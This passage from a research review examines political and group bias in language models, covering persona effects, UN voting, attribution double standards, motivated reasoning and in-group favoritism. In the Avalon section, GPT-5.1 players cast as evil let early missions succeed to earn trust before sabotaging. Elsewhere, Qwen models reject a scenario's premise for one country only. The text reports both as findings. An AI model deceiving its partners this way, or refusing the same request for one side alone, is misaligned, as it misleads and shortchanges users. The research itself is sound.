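| None | None (correlation 0.02) |
| Helpful AI assistant | Weak (0.21) |
| American liberal Democrat | Liberal words are closer to "good" (0.75) |
| American conservative Republican | Conservative words are closer to "good" (0.79) |

The word "us" also moved, pointing partly in the same direction as whichever end of the scale matched the model's liberal or conservative persona. Without a persona, "us" didn't line up with either end. Seven other models changed in much the same way. The changes also resembled the differences between simpler word maps that the researchers had built from liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

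This is the best evidence so far that models can keep track of each side's views without favoring either side. The model has learned how each party sees the world, and a one-sentence instruction is enough to make it express either view. This fits the idea that a partisan cue reveals partisanship that averaging had hidden. But the evidence covers only associations with single words, and a model with no general preference for the word "liberal" could still give left-leaning answers about taxes.

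Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect whether statements are true when the model has no persona. When the model was given a partisan persona, the probes' readings on controversial statements slanted toward that persona's politics, which is a reason to use such probes with caution.

### Remembering allies

In games with hidden teams, such as The Resistance: Avalon, players have to work out alliances that others are trying to conceal. In the five-player version of Avalon, three players are good and two are evil, and the evil players know each other. Leaders propose teams for missions, everyone votes, and an evil player on a mission can secretly make it fail. One good player, Merlin, also knows who is evil but has to hide that knowledge.

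In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games. In one run of 50 games, the same five named players kept notes about one another. They mentioned earlier games 105 times in their discussions, and their notes seemed to affect whom they chose for missions. After game 20, the two players praised most in the notes took 150 places on approved missions, 46% more than the 103 taken by the two praised least.

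But what the players remembered may have been useless. The game reveals everyone's role at the end and then deals new roles at random, so last game's traitor is no more likely than anyone else to be the next traitor. All five players were also the same model, so they had few lasting differences in character to discover, apart from any habits their own notes encouraged. One player, Bob, warned in game 35 that relying on past games "can be a trap." The comparison also involves only two players on each side, so some of the gap may reflect luck in the roles they drew.

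The notes also provide little evidence about whether the players could detect enemies. The players described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil, but they wrote the notes after learning the roles.

The evil players showed some skill at hiding their alliance. In 9 of the 12 games played at medium or high reasoning effort, they let early missions succeed, apparently to earn trust before sabotaging later ones. This strategy requires some idea of what the other players will infer. The evil players used it in none of the six matching low-effort games, but in 36% of the other five-player games, which were also all low-effort.

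The experiment tests memory for reputations more than memory for allies. A researcher could test memory for allies by keeping the teams fixed for several games without revealing them, then moving one player to the other team and measuring how long the other players take to detect the switch.

### Votes at the United Nations

Countries often vote in blocs at the United Nations, so these votes are a natural test of whether a model can identify them. The results are easy to misread, because a model whose votes match Brazil's may be predicting how a country like Brazil would vote, siding with Brazil's bloc, or just approving of the resolution.

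*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by telling the model which country it represented, so that its answers could be right or wrong. The study used Security Council records from 1994 to 2024 and asked models to pick a country's real co-sponsor for a draft resolution. GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time from two candidates and 46% from five, where guessing would give 50% and 20%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 58% and 27%.

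GPT-4o also scored 0.82 at predicting countries' votes, on a measure that gives equal weight to votes for, votes against and abstentions. Always predicting a vote in favor would score 0.33. But only 16 of the 17,430 votes were against, so those 16 votes carry a third of the weight. The votes are also public, so the model may have remembered some of them.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, told four models to vote in the UN General Assembly as the representative of an unnamed country. Across 5,602 votes from 1946 to 2012, the models agreed most with delegates from Latin America and from western and central Africa. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a leaning toward particular alliances. But a model representing an unnamed country might sensibly guess how a typical member votes, and most members aren't Western powers,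 so we can't tell from these votes whether the models prefer those alliances.

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) told four models not to assume that they represented any country and to judge 5,555 adopted resolutions on their content. Chupilkin then placed the models on the same scale as real countries, using a method that gives more weight to divisive votes. For the period since 2001, three of the models were closer to Russia than to any other permanent member of the Security Council, and all four were furthest from the United States.

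| Model | Closest permanent member, 2001–2025 | Support for all resolutions | Support for the 2,104 that the US opposed and China and Russia backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Russia | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini | Russia | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | Russia | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | France | 37.8% | 36.1% |

All four models supported the resolutions in the last column less often than resolutions in general. A model that sided with China and Russia against the United States should have supported them more often. GPT-5 was close to Russia's position mainly because it voted for almost everything, including resolutions that the United States opposed.

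Chupilkin suggests that the models were approving of broad principles, and the examples support this. All four voted for a resolution on the right to food that passed 187 to 2, with the United States against. A government may reject such a text because of its provisions on trade or financing, while a model with no national interest responds mostly to the statement that hunger is wrong. This explanation fits DeepSeek less well, since it opposed 45% of the resolutions. DeepSeek's Chinese origin doesn't explain its votes either, because they were closest to France's.

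A researcher could test whether alliances affect a model's answers by writing new resolutions and changing only the countries named as sponsors. A model that tracks blocs should change its prediction of which countries will vote in favor. The vote it would cast itself should stay the same unless it also favors one side.

### A memory test for models

Much of the evidence that people track alliances without being asked to comes from the "who said what" test, in which people trying to recall who made each statement tend to confuse speakers from the same side. Nobody seems to have published a version for language models. One obstacle is that the conversation usually stays in the model's input, so the test doesn't require the model to recall who said what from memory.

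*Mine or Yours?* (2026) shows that such mistakes can be rare. The researchers gave a model and its partner one priority each for a task, then asked the model which priority it had been given. After reading a signed message from the partner, neither Qwen nor Llama ever named the partner's priority. When the message was unsigned, Qwen did so 15% of the time and Llama still never did. Mistakes became common only when the researchers fed the partner's internal memory directly into the model. Both models then claimed the partner's priority about half the time, and far more often at a stronger setting. The study tested whether models confuse themselves with a partner, not whether they confuse members of a group with each other, but it suggests that errors are rare when text is clearly labeled.

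A memory test could measure the probability a model gives each speaker instead of counting its errors. Suppose eight speakers belong to two invented parties of four, and the model gives the correct speaker of a sentence a 90% chance. If it gives 2% to each of the three other members of the speaker's party and 1% to each of the four members of the rival party, it is twice as likely to confuse the speaker with any one ally as with any one rival. If it ignored party, all seven would get about the same probability. A researcher could also replace the transcript with short notes the model had written about the conversation, so that the model could actually forget.

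The sentences would have to be about something neutral, such as the weather. Otherwise the model could assign a remark about gun control to a Democrat from its content alone. As in the human studies, the speakers should also differ in race or sex, and some conversations should leave out the speakers' parties, to show whether adding parties reduces sorting by race but not by sex. Invented parties and a new setting would make it harder for the model to recognize the experiment and reproduce the published result.

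## Judging claims by their source, and motivated reasoning

A model may apply a partisan double standard, judging a statement by which side the speaker is on. A test for this keeps the text the same and changes only the side it is attributed to. Suppose a model rates a paragraph on border security 7 out of 10 when it is attributed to a Republican and 5 when it is attributed to a Democrat. Because the wording is identical, the difference must come from the attribution.

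One paragraph isn't enough to explain the gap. The model may dislike Democrats, or it may just find the Democrat's version odd because border security is a Republican theme. A second paragraph, on a Democratic theme, helps to separate these explanations. A model that favors Republicans should prefer the Republican's version of both paragraphs, while a model that favors claims that suit their authors should prefer the Democrat's version of the second.

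### Names and labels

Vallejo Vera and Driggers's *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes one of the earlier experiments of this kind. It repeated a study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which ten people read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. The original researchers had removed the real party names and randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the center-left Social Democrats, the center-right People's Party, the far-right Freedom Party or no party. One vague statement called for "a modern and objective immigration policy."

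Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave all 200 statements, in all five versions, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The human coders had rated statements as more positive with the Green label and more negative with the Freedom Party label, and the two centrist labels had made no difference. The models' ratings shifted in the same directions, but the centrist labels affected them too. The Green label raised the chance of a "positive" rating by 13.9 percentage points and the Social Democratic label raised it by 6.7, while the Freedom Party label lowered it by 15.9. The People's Party label had a weak negative effect that was statistically significant in only some analyses.

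Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels affect models more than people. In an analysis that allows for differences between statements, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" mark by 46 points in models and 22 points in people. Some of that difference may reflect the models' consistency, because this type of analysis measures an effect relative to the unexplained variation in the answers, and a model set to give its most likely answer varies less than ten people who disagree with each other. The Social Democratic label is better evidence for the conclusion because its estimated effect on the human coders was zero.

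*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about labels that identify a comment's writer as human or AI. It compared how people and models judge the logic of comments on news headlines, and found that these labels biased people more. The two studies tested different kinds of label, so they don't contradict each other, but they do count against any general rule that models are more easily swayed.

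The Austrian task also involves interpreting a statement, and knowing who made it often helps with that. Someone who knows the Freedom Party's record is probably right to read "modern and objective" as a call for less immigration. So the experiment shows that the models link each party to its goals, which is alliance tracking or something close to it, but it doesn't show that they apply different standards to the parties.

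*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) avoids much of this problem by using sentences whose tone should stay the same whoever they are about. For example, "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" is praise for anybody. Changing the politician's name still changed the sentiment labels of every model tested, across nearly 25 million results in six languages. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, with 1.9 billion data points, in which models penalized right-wing politicians and favored left-wing ones. That pattern is closer to a partisan double standard, although labeling a sentence's tone is a very different task from deciding whether a politician is lying.

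*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) measured how much models agreed with statements instead. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 disputed topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to "a person," to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

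When the prompt gave no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt named a person from China as the source. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 percentage points across all topics. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok, 5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 3 for o3-mini.

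Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but some of their results don't fit that description well. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement with statements rose slightly when they were attributed to a Chinese person (by 1.2 points) and fell slightly when they were attributed to an American (by 1.5 points). Mistral's results were much the same. These differences are small, but a general bias against Chinese people should have lowered agreement on Gaza too.

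### Claims that don't suit their author

The most extreme case in the study was a statement, written by Grok, calling for Taiwan to be recognized as an independent country. DeepSeek gave it 85% agreement when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China." DeepSeek's explanation for the first score was mostly about the quality of the argument. Its explanation for the second was that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China, and so shouldn't support independence.

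Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, suggests that the model reacted to a mismatch between the author and the claim. If so, a Chinese author who opposed independence would have lost little or nothing. This would also explain the results on Gaza, where a typical Chinese position may have seemed closer to the statements.

One statement can't establish this, and DeepSeek may be a special case. It rated a similar statement 50% with no source, but 0% when told it had written the statement itself. Its written reasoning moved between assessing the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's position. Training may have taught DeepSeek a specific rule about what Chinese speakers, including itself, can say about Taiwan.

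Loi therefore ran a larger test and registered its design in advance. The test used two short, opposing arguments on each of three topics: American AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on public debt and Swiss nuclear power. Loi credited each argument to pairs of organizations that mostly had different politics, and asked for each rating in a separate conversation so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. Five chat models and one automated evaluator gave 2,976 usable ratings of argument strength, from 0 to 1. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated the two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an antiwar organization, and the College Republicans.

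| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The effect of the name depended on the argument's content, because changing the name produced a large gap in scores for one argument and almost none for the other. If the model had simply disliked CODEPINK, both arguments should have scored lower under its name by about the same amount. If the national security argument had just been worse, it should have scored lower by the same amount under both names. Even together, these two effects would produce about the same gap for both arguments.

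GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all showed effects of this type on at least one German and one Swiss comparison, but GPT-4o and the automated evaluator showed little sign of them on any pair.

Poor fit is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't easily explain some of these results. The College Republicans lost almost nothing by making a civil rights argument, though that would presumably seem out of character too. Sonnet 4.5 also reacted differently to the far-right AfD and the Young Liberals, even though Loi had placed them on the same side of the German debt debate. The names may have differed in other ways, such as how much expertise they suggest, though a student group wouldn't normally be considered an authority on national security. Loi also didn't include versions without a name, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the College Republicans'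 name raised it.

If fit matters most, party labels should have little effect on claims that suit neither party. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) added the labels "Proud Democrat" and "Proud Republican" to 552 politically neutral claims and compared models before and after post-training. Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B slightly more doubtful of claims with the Republican label relative to those with the Democratic label, but it had the opposite effect on OLMo 2 32B. The changes were small and inconsistent, so they don't suggest that post-training teaches a general distrust of one party. They are weaker evidence about fit, because they show how much post-training changed the labels' effect, not how large that effect was.

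### When the source is evidence

It is sometimes reasonable to consider who is speaking. Loi distinguishes claims that readers can check from claims they have to take on trust. Once someone has checked the steps of a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. But if an economist reports what unpublished figures show, readers have to consider whether this economist would tell the truth about them.

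Suppose that a government's tax cut is equally likely to have worked or failed, and an economist who has seen the figures says that it failed. If the economist belongs to the governing party, they might admit a failure 60% of the time and wrongly report one only 5% of the time. An opposition economist might report a real failure 95% of the time, but also call a success a failure 70% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the tax cut failed is then:

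- after the governing party's economist says so: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%
- after the opposition's economist says so: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%

A model that gave both reports equal weight would ignore relevant information. A model would have a double standard only if it made this adjustment for one party but not the other, without evidence that their economists differ in honesty.

In this example, the unexpected report is the more convincing one, because the economist had a reason not to make it. Models sometimes respond this way. In a set of exploratory conversations that Loi held before the main test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an argument for loosening Germany's debt limit 0.65 with no source and 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a liberal politician known for strict budgets. It explained that Lindner's change of position made the case more credible. But when the prompt credited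 an argument for keeping the limit to Saskia Esken, a leader of the center-left Social Democrats, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because the argument seemed inconsistent with the party's usual stance. An unexpected position thus helped Lindner and hurt Esken. (Each conversation contained several ratings in a row, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.)

The model may have treated the attribution to Esken as doubtful, which would be reasonable but would not justify a lower score. The prompt contained the whole argument and asked for a rating of its strength. Loi's main complaint is that the models' explanations fail to separate three questions: whether Esken made the argument, whether Esken is a reliable source on public debt, and whether the reasoning is good. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its score, but the ratings alone show that names affected a judgment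 in which they should have mattered little.

### The same act by two countries

A double standard can apply to acts as well as to claims. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested this with 61 scenarios about invented violations of international law, including war crimes, genocide and attacks on other countries. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in which country was the aggressor and which the target. Place names were generic, such as "Eastville," and the events were set in the future so that no model could have read about them.

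Seven models with downloadable weights each answered 800 pairs of prompts, which asked them to classify an act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and gave five scores from 0 to 3, for differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. The total ranges from 0, for equal treatment, to 15, for the greatest possible difference.

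Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the test compared country pairs in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with an equal number that were either at peace, such as France and Germany, or fictional. Every model treated the two countries in a pair less evenly when they were in conflict or tension, by margins from 0.5 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.1 points for Qwen3.5 122B. The highest average scores were for China and Taiwan (5.3) and Russia and Ukraine (5.2), while Ethiopia and Eritrea averaged only 2.9.

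Some of the differences arose because a model refused to answer, or declared the scenario false, for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5 122B rejected the premise for just one country in 22% of the conflict and tension pairs, and the larger Qwen3.5 397B did so in 14%. No other model exceeded 3%. When Abboud and colleagues left out pairs with a rejected premise, Qwen3.5 122B's score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Refusing both versions can also make a model look fair without making it useful. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest score partly because it often did this.

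Poor fit may also explain many of these rejections. A Taiwanese invasion of China is much harder to imagine than a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a model might call the first scenario false because it seems absurd. When the models were told to accept the premise, the scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax M2.7 fell, as this explanation predicts. The Qwen models were also much less even-handed when China was involved than with other countries. Their developer is a Chinese company, so a rule it set could be responsible. Whatever the cause, a user who gets a legal analysis when asking about one country may be told that nothing happened when asking the same question about its rival.

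Claude's scores agreed only moderately with those of two human judges on 50 pairs, though agreement was much better on the half that the researchers had picked at random. Hiding the country names from Claude barely changed its scores, so its own views of the countries are unlikely to explain the results. A more serious limitation is that the total measures how unevenly a model treats two countries, not which one it favors. A model that treated Russia more harshly in one scenario and Ukraine more harshly in the next would get a high total without favoring either country overall.

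### Models playing partisans

The strongest evidence of a partisan double standard comes from models playing a character. Yeste and colleagues took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the center-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the center-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. They replaced the names of the leaders and parties with placeholders and had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, judge every post as each of 300 characters. Each character judged each post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name, and could support it (+1), reject it (−1) or stay neutral (0).

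The character descriptions included a biography and scores on moral or cultural values, but not a political position. In a separate conversation, the model rated each character on a left-right political scale, and the researchers used these ratings only to sort the results.

Naming any of the leaders reduced support for the same words, by 0.10 for Sánchez, 0.10 for Feijóo and 0.19 for Abascal. Characters on the left penalized Sánchez least and Abascal most, while those on the right penalized Feijóo least and Sánchez most. On most topics, naming the leader closest to a character's politics reduced support little or not at all, but on corruption, every name reduced support in every group, including the leader's own side.

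The left and right characters were each easier on their own side, and how well a post suited its named author can't explain their disagreement. Many posts suited one leader better than another, because a post that defends the government sounds like Sánchez even without his name on it. But both groups judged the same posts under the same names, so any mismatch was the same for both, and only the character differed.

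The model also seems to have learned the pattern from text about real Spaniards. In 48 official surveys between April 2022 and October 2026, left, center and right respondents on average ranked the three leaders in the same order as the matching characters did. The match held in every survey up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. It weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025, as real voters revised their opinions of the leaders in ways the model could not have learned about.

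This is good evidence of imitation. A cue about who is speaking brings out a bias that a neutral prompt may hide, as the earlier example of averaging over partisan writers would suggest. But the researchers told the model to play the character and to take the stated author as given, so we learn little about how it treats Spanish politicians when it isn't playing a character.

### Does a model want a conclusion?

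A model can apply a double standard without motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a preferred conclusion. It might rate one party's figures as less reliable because its training text says they are often wrong. It might also treat the attribution to a named politician as doubtful, or predict what a partisan would say. To show motivated reasoning, an experiment has to change which conclusion is preferred while keeping the evidence and prior beliefs the same.

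Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave models the materials from four experiments that had tried to induce motivated reasoning in a total of 8,558 people. In the first, people read about a 2007 energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation afterwards, which was meant to make them want to agree with their party. Others expected to justify their opinion, which was meant to make them want to be accurate. The first group's opinions moved toward their party's position, while the second group's didn't move. In the second experiment, researchers presented fracking and carbon nanotubes with or without political spin. In the third and fourth, they varied how divided the parties seemed over policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts, and asked people to rate arguments for and against.

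Pate and colleagues gave the materials to each of ten models 3,574 times, without assigning the models a persona. They call these "base" models, but they are ordinary post-trained assistants. They then compared the models' pattern across experimental conditions with people's, using a correlation that is 1 when both rank the conditions in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four experiments.

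| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Tax cuts and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Of these figures, only GPT-4o mini's on the energy law and Qwen's on oil drilling and immigration were statistically significant. No model closely matched people in any experiment. The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the fourth experiment, the correlation between opinions and argument ratings was 0.90 for people and between 0.19 and 0.66 for the models.

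Models don't reproduce human motivated reasoning when researchers simply show them what people saw. This is less surprising given that asking people to justify their party affiliation works because they have one, while an assistant without a persona has none. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democratic participants wherever the original studies reported results by party, because most models lean left, but left-leaning answers don't imply a sense of duty to the party. Four of the five reasoning models also failed to give enough answers in at least two experiments, and some models skipped questions more often under particular conditions, which makes the results harder to interpret.

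*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, by Dash and colleagues (2025), reached a different conclusion. The main difference between the studies is that Dash and colleagues first gave their models an identity, such as a political affiliation. Pate and colleagues think this may explain the disagreement, and suggest that any motivation a model shows may depend heavily on its persona.

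*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes how an identity could have this effect by treating motivated reasoning as pattern completion. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people used a table of figures to judge whether a gun control measure had reduced crime. On this account, someone who starts with the thought that their political identity depends on gun control being effective tends to continue with thoughts that fit, and skill with numbers just gives them better ways to dismiss the figures. A language model also continues from the text it is given, so a prompt that makes it a committed Democrat may lead it to produce reasons to dismiss evidence that conflicts with that identity.

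Giving a model a persona doesn't always make it answer as people do. When Pate and colleagues gave some models the demographic profiles of a representative sample and repeated the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, the answers still didn't match the human ones. But that experiment mostly tested whether political spin reduces support for a technology and whether warnings restore it. A persona's party may matter little there, though it matters a great deal when the evidence is about gun control. Age and education are also much weaker cues to a political side than an instruction to be a Democrat.

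A clear effect of personas would not establish that the model has a motive, since an actor playing a Republican can dismiss a study without having any opinion about it. Williams proposes a test for people in which they judge messages saying that the true figure is higher or lower than their own estimate. The same test could rule out prior beliefs as the cause of any bias in a model. Running it with and without a persona would show whether the bias comes from the persona or is there by default, but not whether the model has a motive or only imitates one well.

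In some informal conversations, chatbots seem to fail in a different way, by accepting a conclusion and then not using it. A chatbot that accepts, step by step, that chicken is safe at a lower temperature if it cooks for longer may go back to recommending the standard 165°F in its next reply. Chatbots have also agreed that a country's missiles were aimed at military targets, then written as though they hadn't agreed. People do this too, and perhaps some of what looks like defending a belief is a failure to use a new conclusion.

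These examples are suggestive at best. They come from a few long conversations in which the user had a theory, pushed the chatbot toward it and asked the chatbot to explain its own mistakes, which it may have done by agreeing with the user. Developers also have good reasons to train chatbots to be cautious about food safety and wars, and that training alone could explain why the answers returned to the official line. Chatbots also lose track of conclusions on neutral topics. The evidence would be stronger if they dropped unwelcome conclusions more often than equally complicated neutral ones, such as the best way to stack boxes.

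## Favoring one's own group

Researchers test for in-group favoritism separately in what language models say and in what they give, because a model could show it in one and not the other. To study speech, they have models write about "us" and "them", then score the tone of the text. To study giving, they have models divide points between members of two groups, much as Tajfel had boys divide money.

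### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 sentences from each of 77 models, half beginning with "We are" and half with "They are." Base models continued the sentence from those two words alone. Assistants tend to produce repetitive text from such short prompts, so most of them also received a random sentence from the web as context. After removing very short and repetitive sentences, the researchers used a separate model, trained to classify tone, to label each remaining sentence positive, neutral or negative. Ten other ways of scoring tone gave broadly similar results.

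For each model, the researchers calculated two odds ratios, adjusting for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. In-group solidarity compares how often "We are" and "They are" sentences are positive, and out-group hostility compares how often they are negative. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose 30% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, which gives odds of 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.93 would raise the odds to 0.83, so about 45% of its "We are" sentences would be positive. (Hu and colleagues describe this ratio as "93% more likely," which makes the difference sound larger than it is.)

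Of the 56 models that received only the two words as a prompt, all but four showed in-group solidarity and all but six showed out-group hostility. For comparison, the researchers scored sentences that began with the same words in four large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining.

| Who wrote the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| People, in web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
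| 56 models given the bare two words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |

Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average, 44 on solidarity and 42 on hostility. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

To find where the difference originates, Hu and colleagues trained three families of small models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, with the results shown in the last row of the table. Hostility toward the other group rose more than solidarity with one's own. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, the new ratio would make 62% of its "They are" sentences negative, compared with 31% before. The smallest GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America" after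 training on Republican posts and "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic posts.

The researchers then repeated the training after deleting some of the tweets' positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they." Deleting half of them made little difference. After they deleted all of them, GPT-2 was about as biased as before training on the tweets, or less, and its in-group solidarity almost disappeared.

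This is good evidence that models pick up the tone of "us" and "them" from human text. It also suggests that they learn something fairly specific. The remaining tweets still came from committed partisans, who presumably still attacked the other party by name, but training on them wasn't enough to make the model praise "us" and insult "them." If the model had learned a general habit of taking sides from those tweets, it should have kept more of the bias.

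It is also unclear whose group "we" refers to. A base model has no group of its own, so it completes "We are" as people tend to. One of the study's examples, "We are a group of talented young people," could come from a company's website, and another apologizes for an inconvenience, as a customer service department would. Businesses, charities and bands describe themselves as "we" and try to sound good, so some of the measured solidarity is probably advertising. The researchers got similar results with other openings, such as "We believe" and "They believe," but advertisers use those too.

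### After post-training

Assistants showed less ingroup solidarity and less outgroup hostility than base models. Their odds ratios were mostly below 2, and several assistants showed no statistically significant solidarity or hostility. When Hu and colleagues compared preference-trained models with their own base models, such as Llama 2 Chat with Llama 2, the trained versions tended to score lower on both measures. Fine-tuning on instructions alone reduced hostility but not solidarity.

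The comparison with preference-trained models isn't entirely fair, because those models received the longer prompt with a random web sentence and the base models didn't. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, Jurassic-2 was less biased on both measures with the longer one, while a version of Google's PaLM 2 was more biased on both. Some of the apparent benefit of preference training may therefore come from the prompt.

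*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the comparison some support, because it used context sentences for its instruction-tuned models and still found differences between kinds of model. The Chinese-language study collected 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models. Some prompts used plain "we" or "they", and others named one of 240 social groups, in the form "As X, we are." Three classifiers labeled the tone of each response by vote, and the resulting labels matched human judgments on 83.5% of a sample of 200.

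Nearly all the models were more positive about "us" and more negative about "them," but many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. At an odds ratio of 1.2, a model that was positive in 30% of its "They are" sentences would be positive in 34% of its "We are" sentences. The larger differences were mostly in base models and reflected hostility to "them" more than warmth toward "us."

Instruction tuning did less to remove toxicity. Liu and colleagues also scored how toxic each response was, from 0 to 1, and nearly all models scored higher for "they," typically by 0.01 to 0.04. Written Chinese has a separate "they" for groups of women, and several models were more toxic after it than after the ordinary "they." Attitudes to particular groups evidently affect these scores as well, since a general preference for "us" wouldn't explain a difference between two words that both refer to other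 people.

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked in two GPT-2 models and two Llama base models for a distinct mechanism for favoring "us," which researchers might then be able to switch off. They estimated how much each connection between the models' internal components contributed to the difference in tone, then disrupted the most important connections. This reduced the bias more than disrupting random connections did, but it also made the models substantially worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text. Further training changed which connections mattered most. In these models, the preference for "us" seems to depend on connections that the models also use to process language in general.

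### Real conversations

Users rarely ask a chatbot to complete a sentence that begins "We are" or "They are," so Hu and colleagues also studied ordinary use. They took every sentence with either opening from two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains more than half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million with 25 models. The two collections yielded 25,395 sentences, about four-fifths of them written by models.

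The models' sentences had odds ratios of 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility, compared with 1.86 and 2.58 for the users' sentences. Users were therefore about as positive about "us" as the models were, but more negative about "them." An earlier version of the study (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) reports the two collections separately, with hostility ratios of 1.40 for ChatGPT and 1.78 for the models in the other collection.

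These figures show that users encounter the pattern, but not that the models have a preference. Someone who asks for a company profile will get sentences that praise "us," and someone writing a war story may get insults about "them." The study didn't separate such requests from cases where a model introduced the contrast unprompted. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that biased requests may have influenced the answers.

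Liu and colleagues got a different result from the Chinese conversations in WildChat. The users' odds ratios were close to 1, while ChatGPT's were about twice as high, so ChatGPT can't simply have been copying the users' tone. It may still have been doing what they asked, since a neutrally worded request for an advertisement produces a glowing advertisement. Liu and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

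### Dividing points

A model that describes "us" warmly might still treat everyone equally when it shares out resources. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this with fifteen OpenAI models, then repeated the main tests on three Claude models. The models acted as agents in small artificial societies, each with eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent had a log of what it had given and received, and of the groups involved. It then made a series of separate test decisions, which let Chen change one condition at a time.

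In the costless version of the task, an agent could not keep any points. The prompt read, "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." In the costly version, the agent could keep as many as it liked.

Suppose a Blue agent divides points between another Blue agent and a Gold agent. In the costless version, it gives 8 to Blue and 2 to Gold. Chen measures favoritism as the difference, which is 6 points here. In the costly version, the agent keeps 4 points, gives 4 to Blue and gives 2 to Gold, so its favoritism is 2 points.

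Chen calculates two effects from these scores:

- The label effect is favoritism with the groups' names visible minus favoritism with the names hidden, when the agent has no history with anyone.
- The history effect is favoritism after the ten rounds minus favoritism without them, with the names visible both times.

If the agent in the example gives each candidate 3 points when the names are hidden, its label effect in the costly task is 2 − 0 = 2. If, after ten rounds, it keeps 1 point and gives 8 to Blue and 1 to Gold, its favoritism is 8 − 1 = 7 and its history effect is 7 − 2 = 5.

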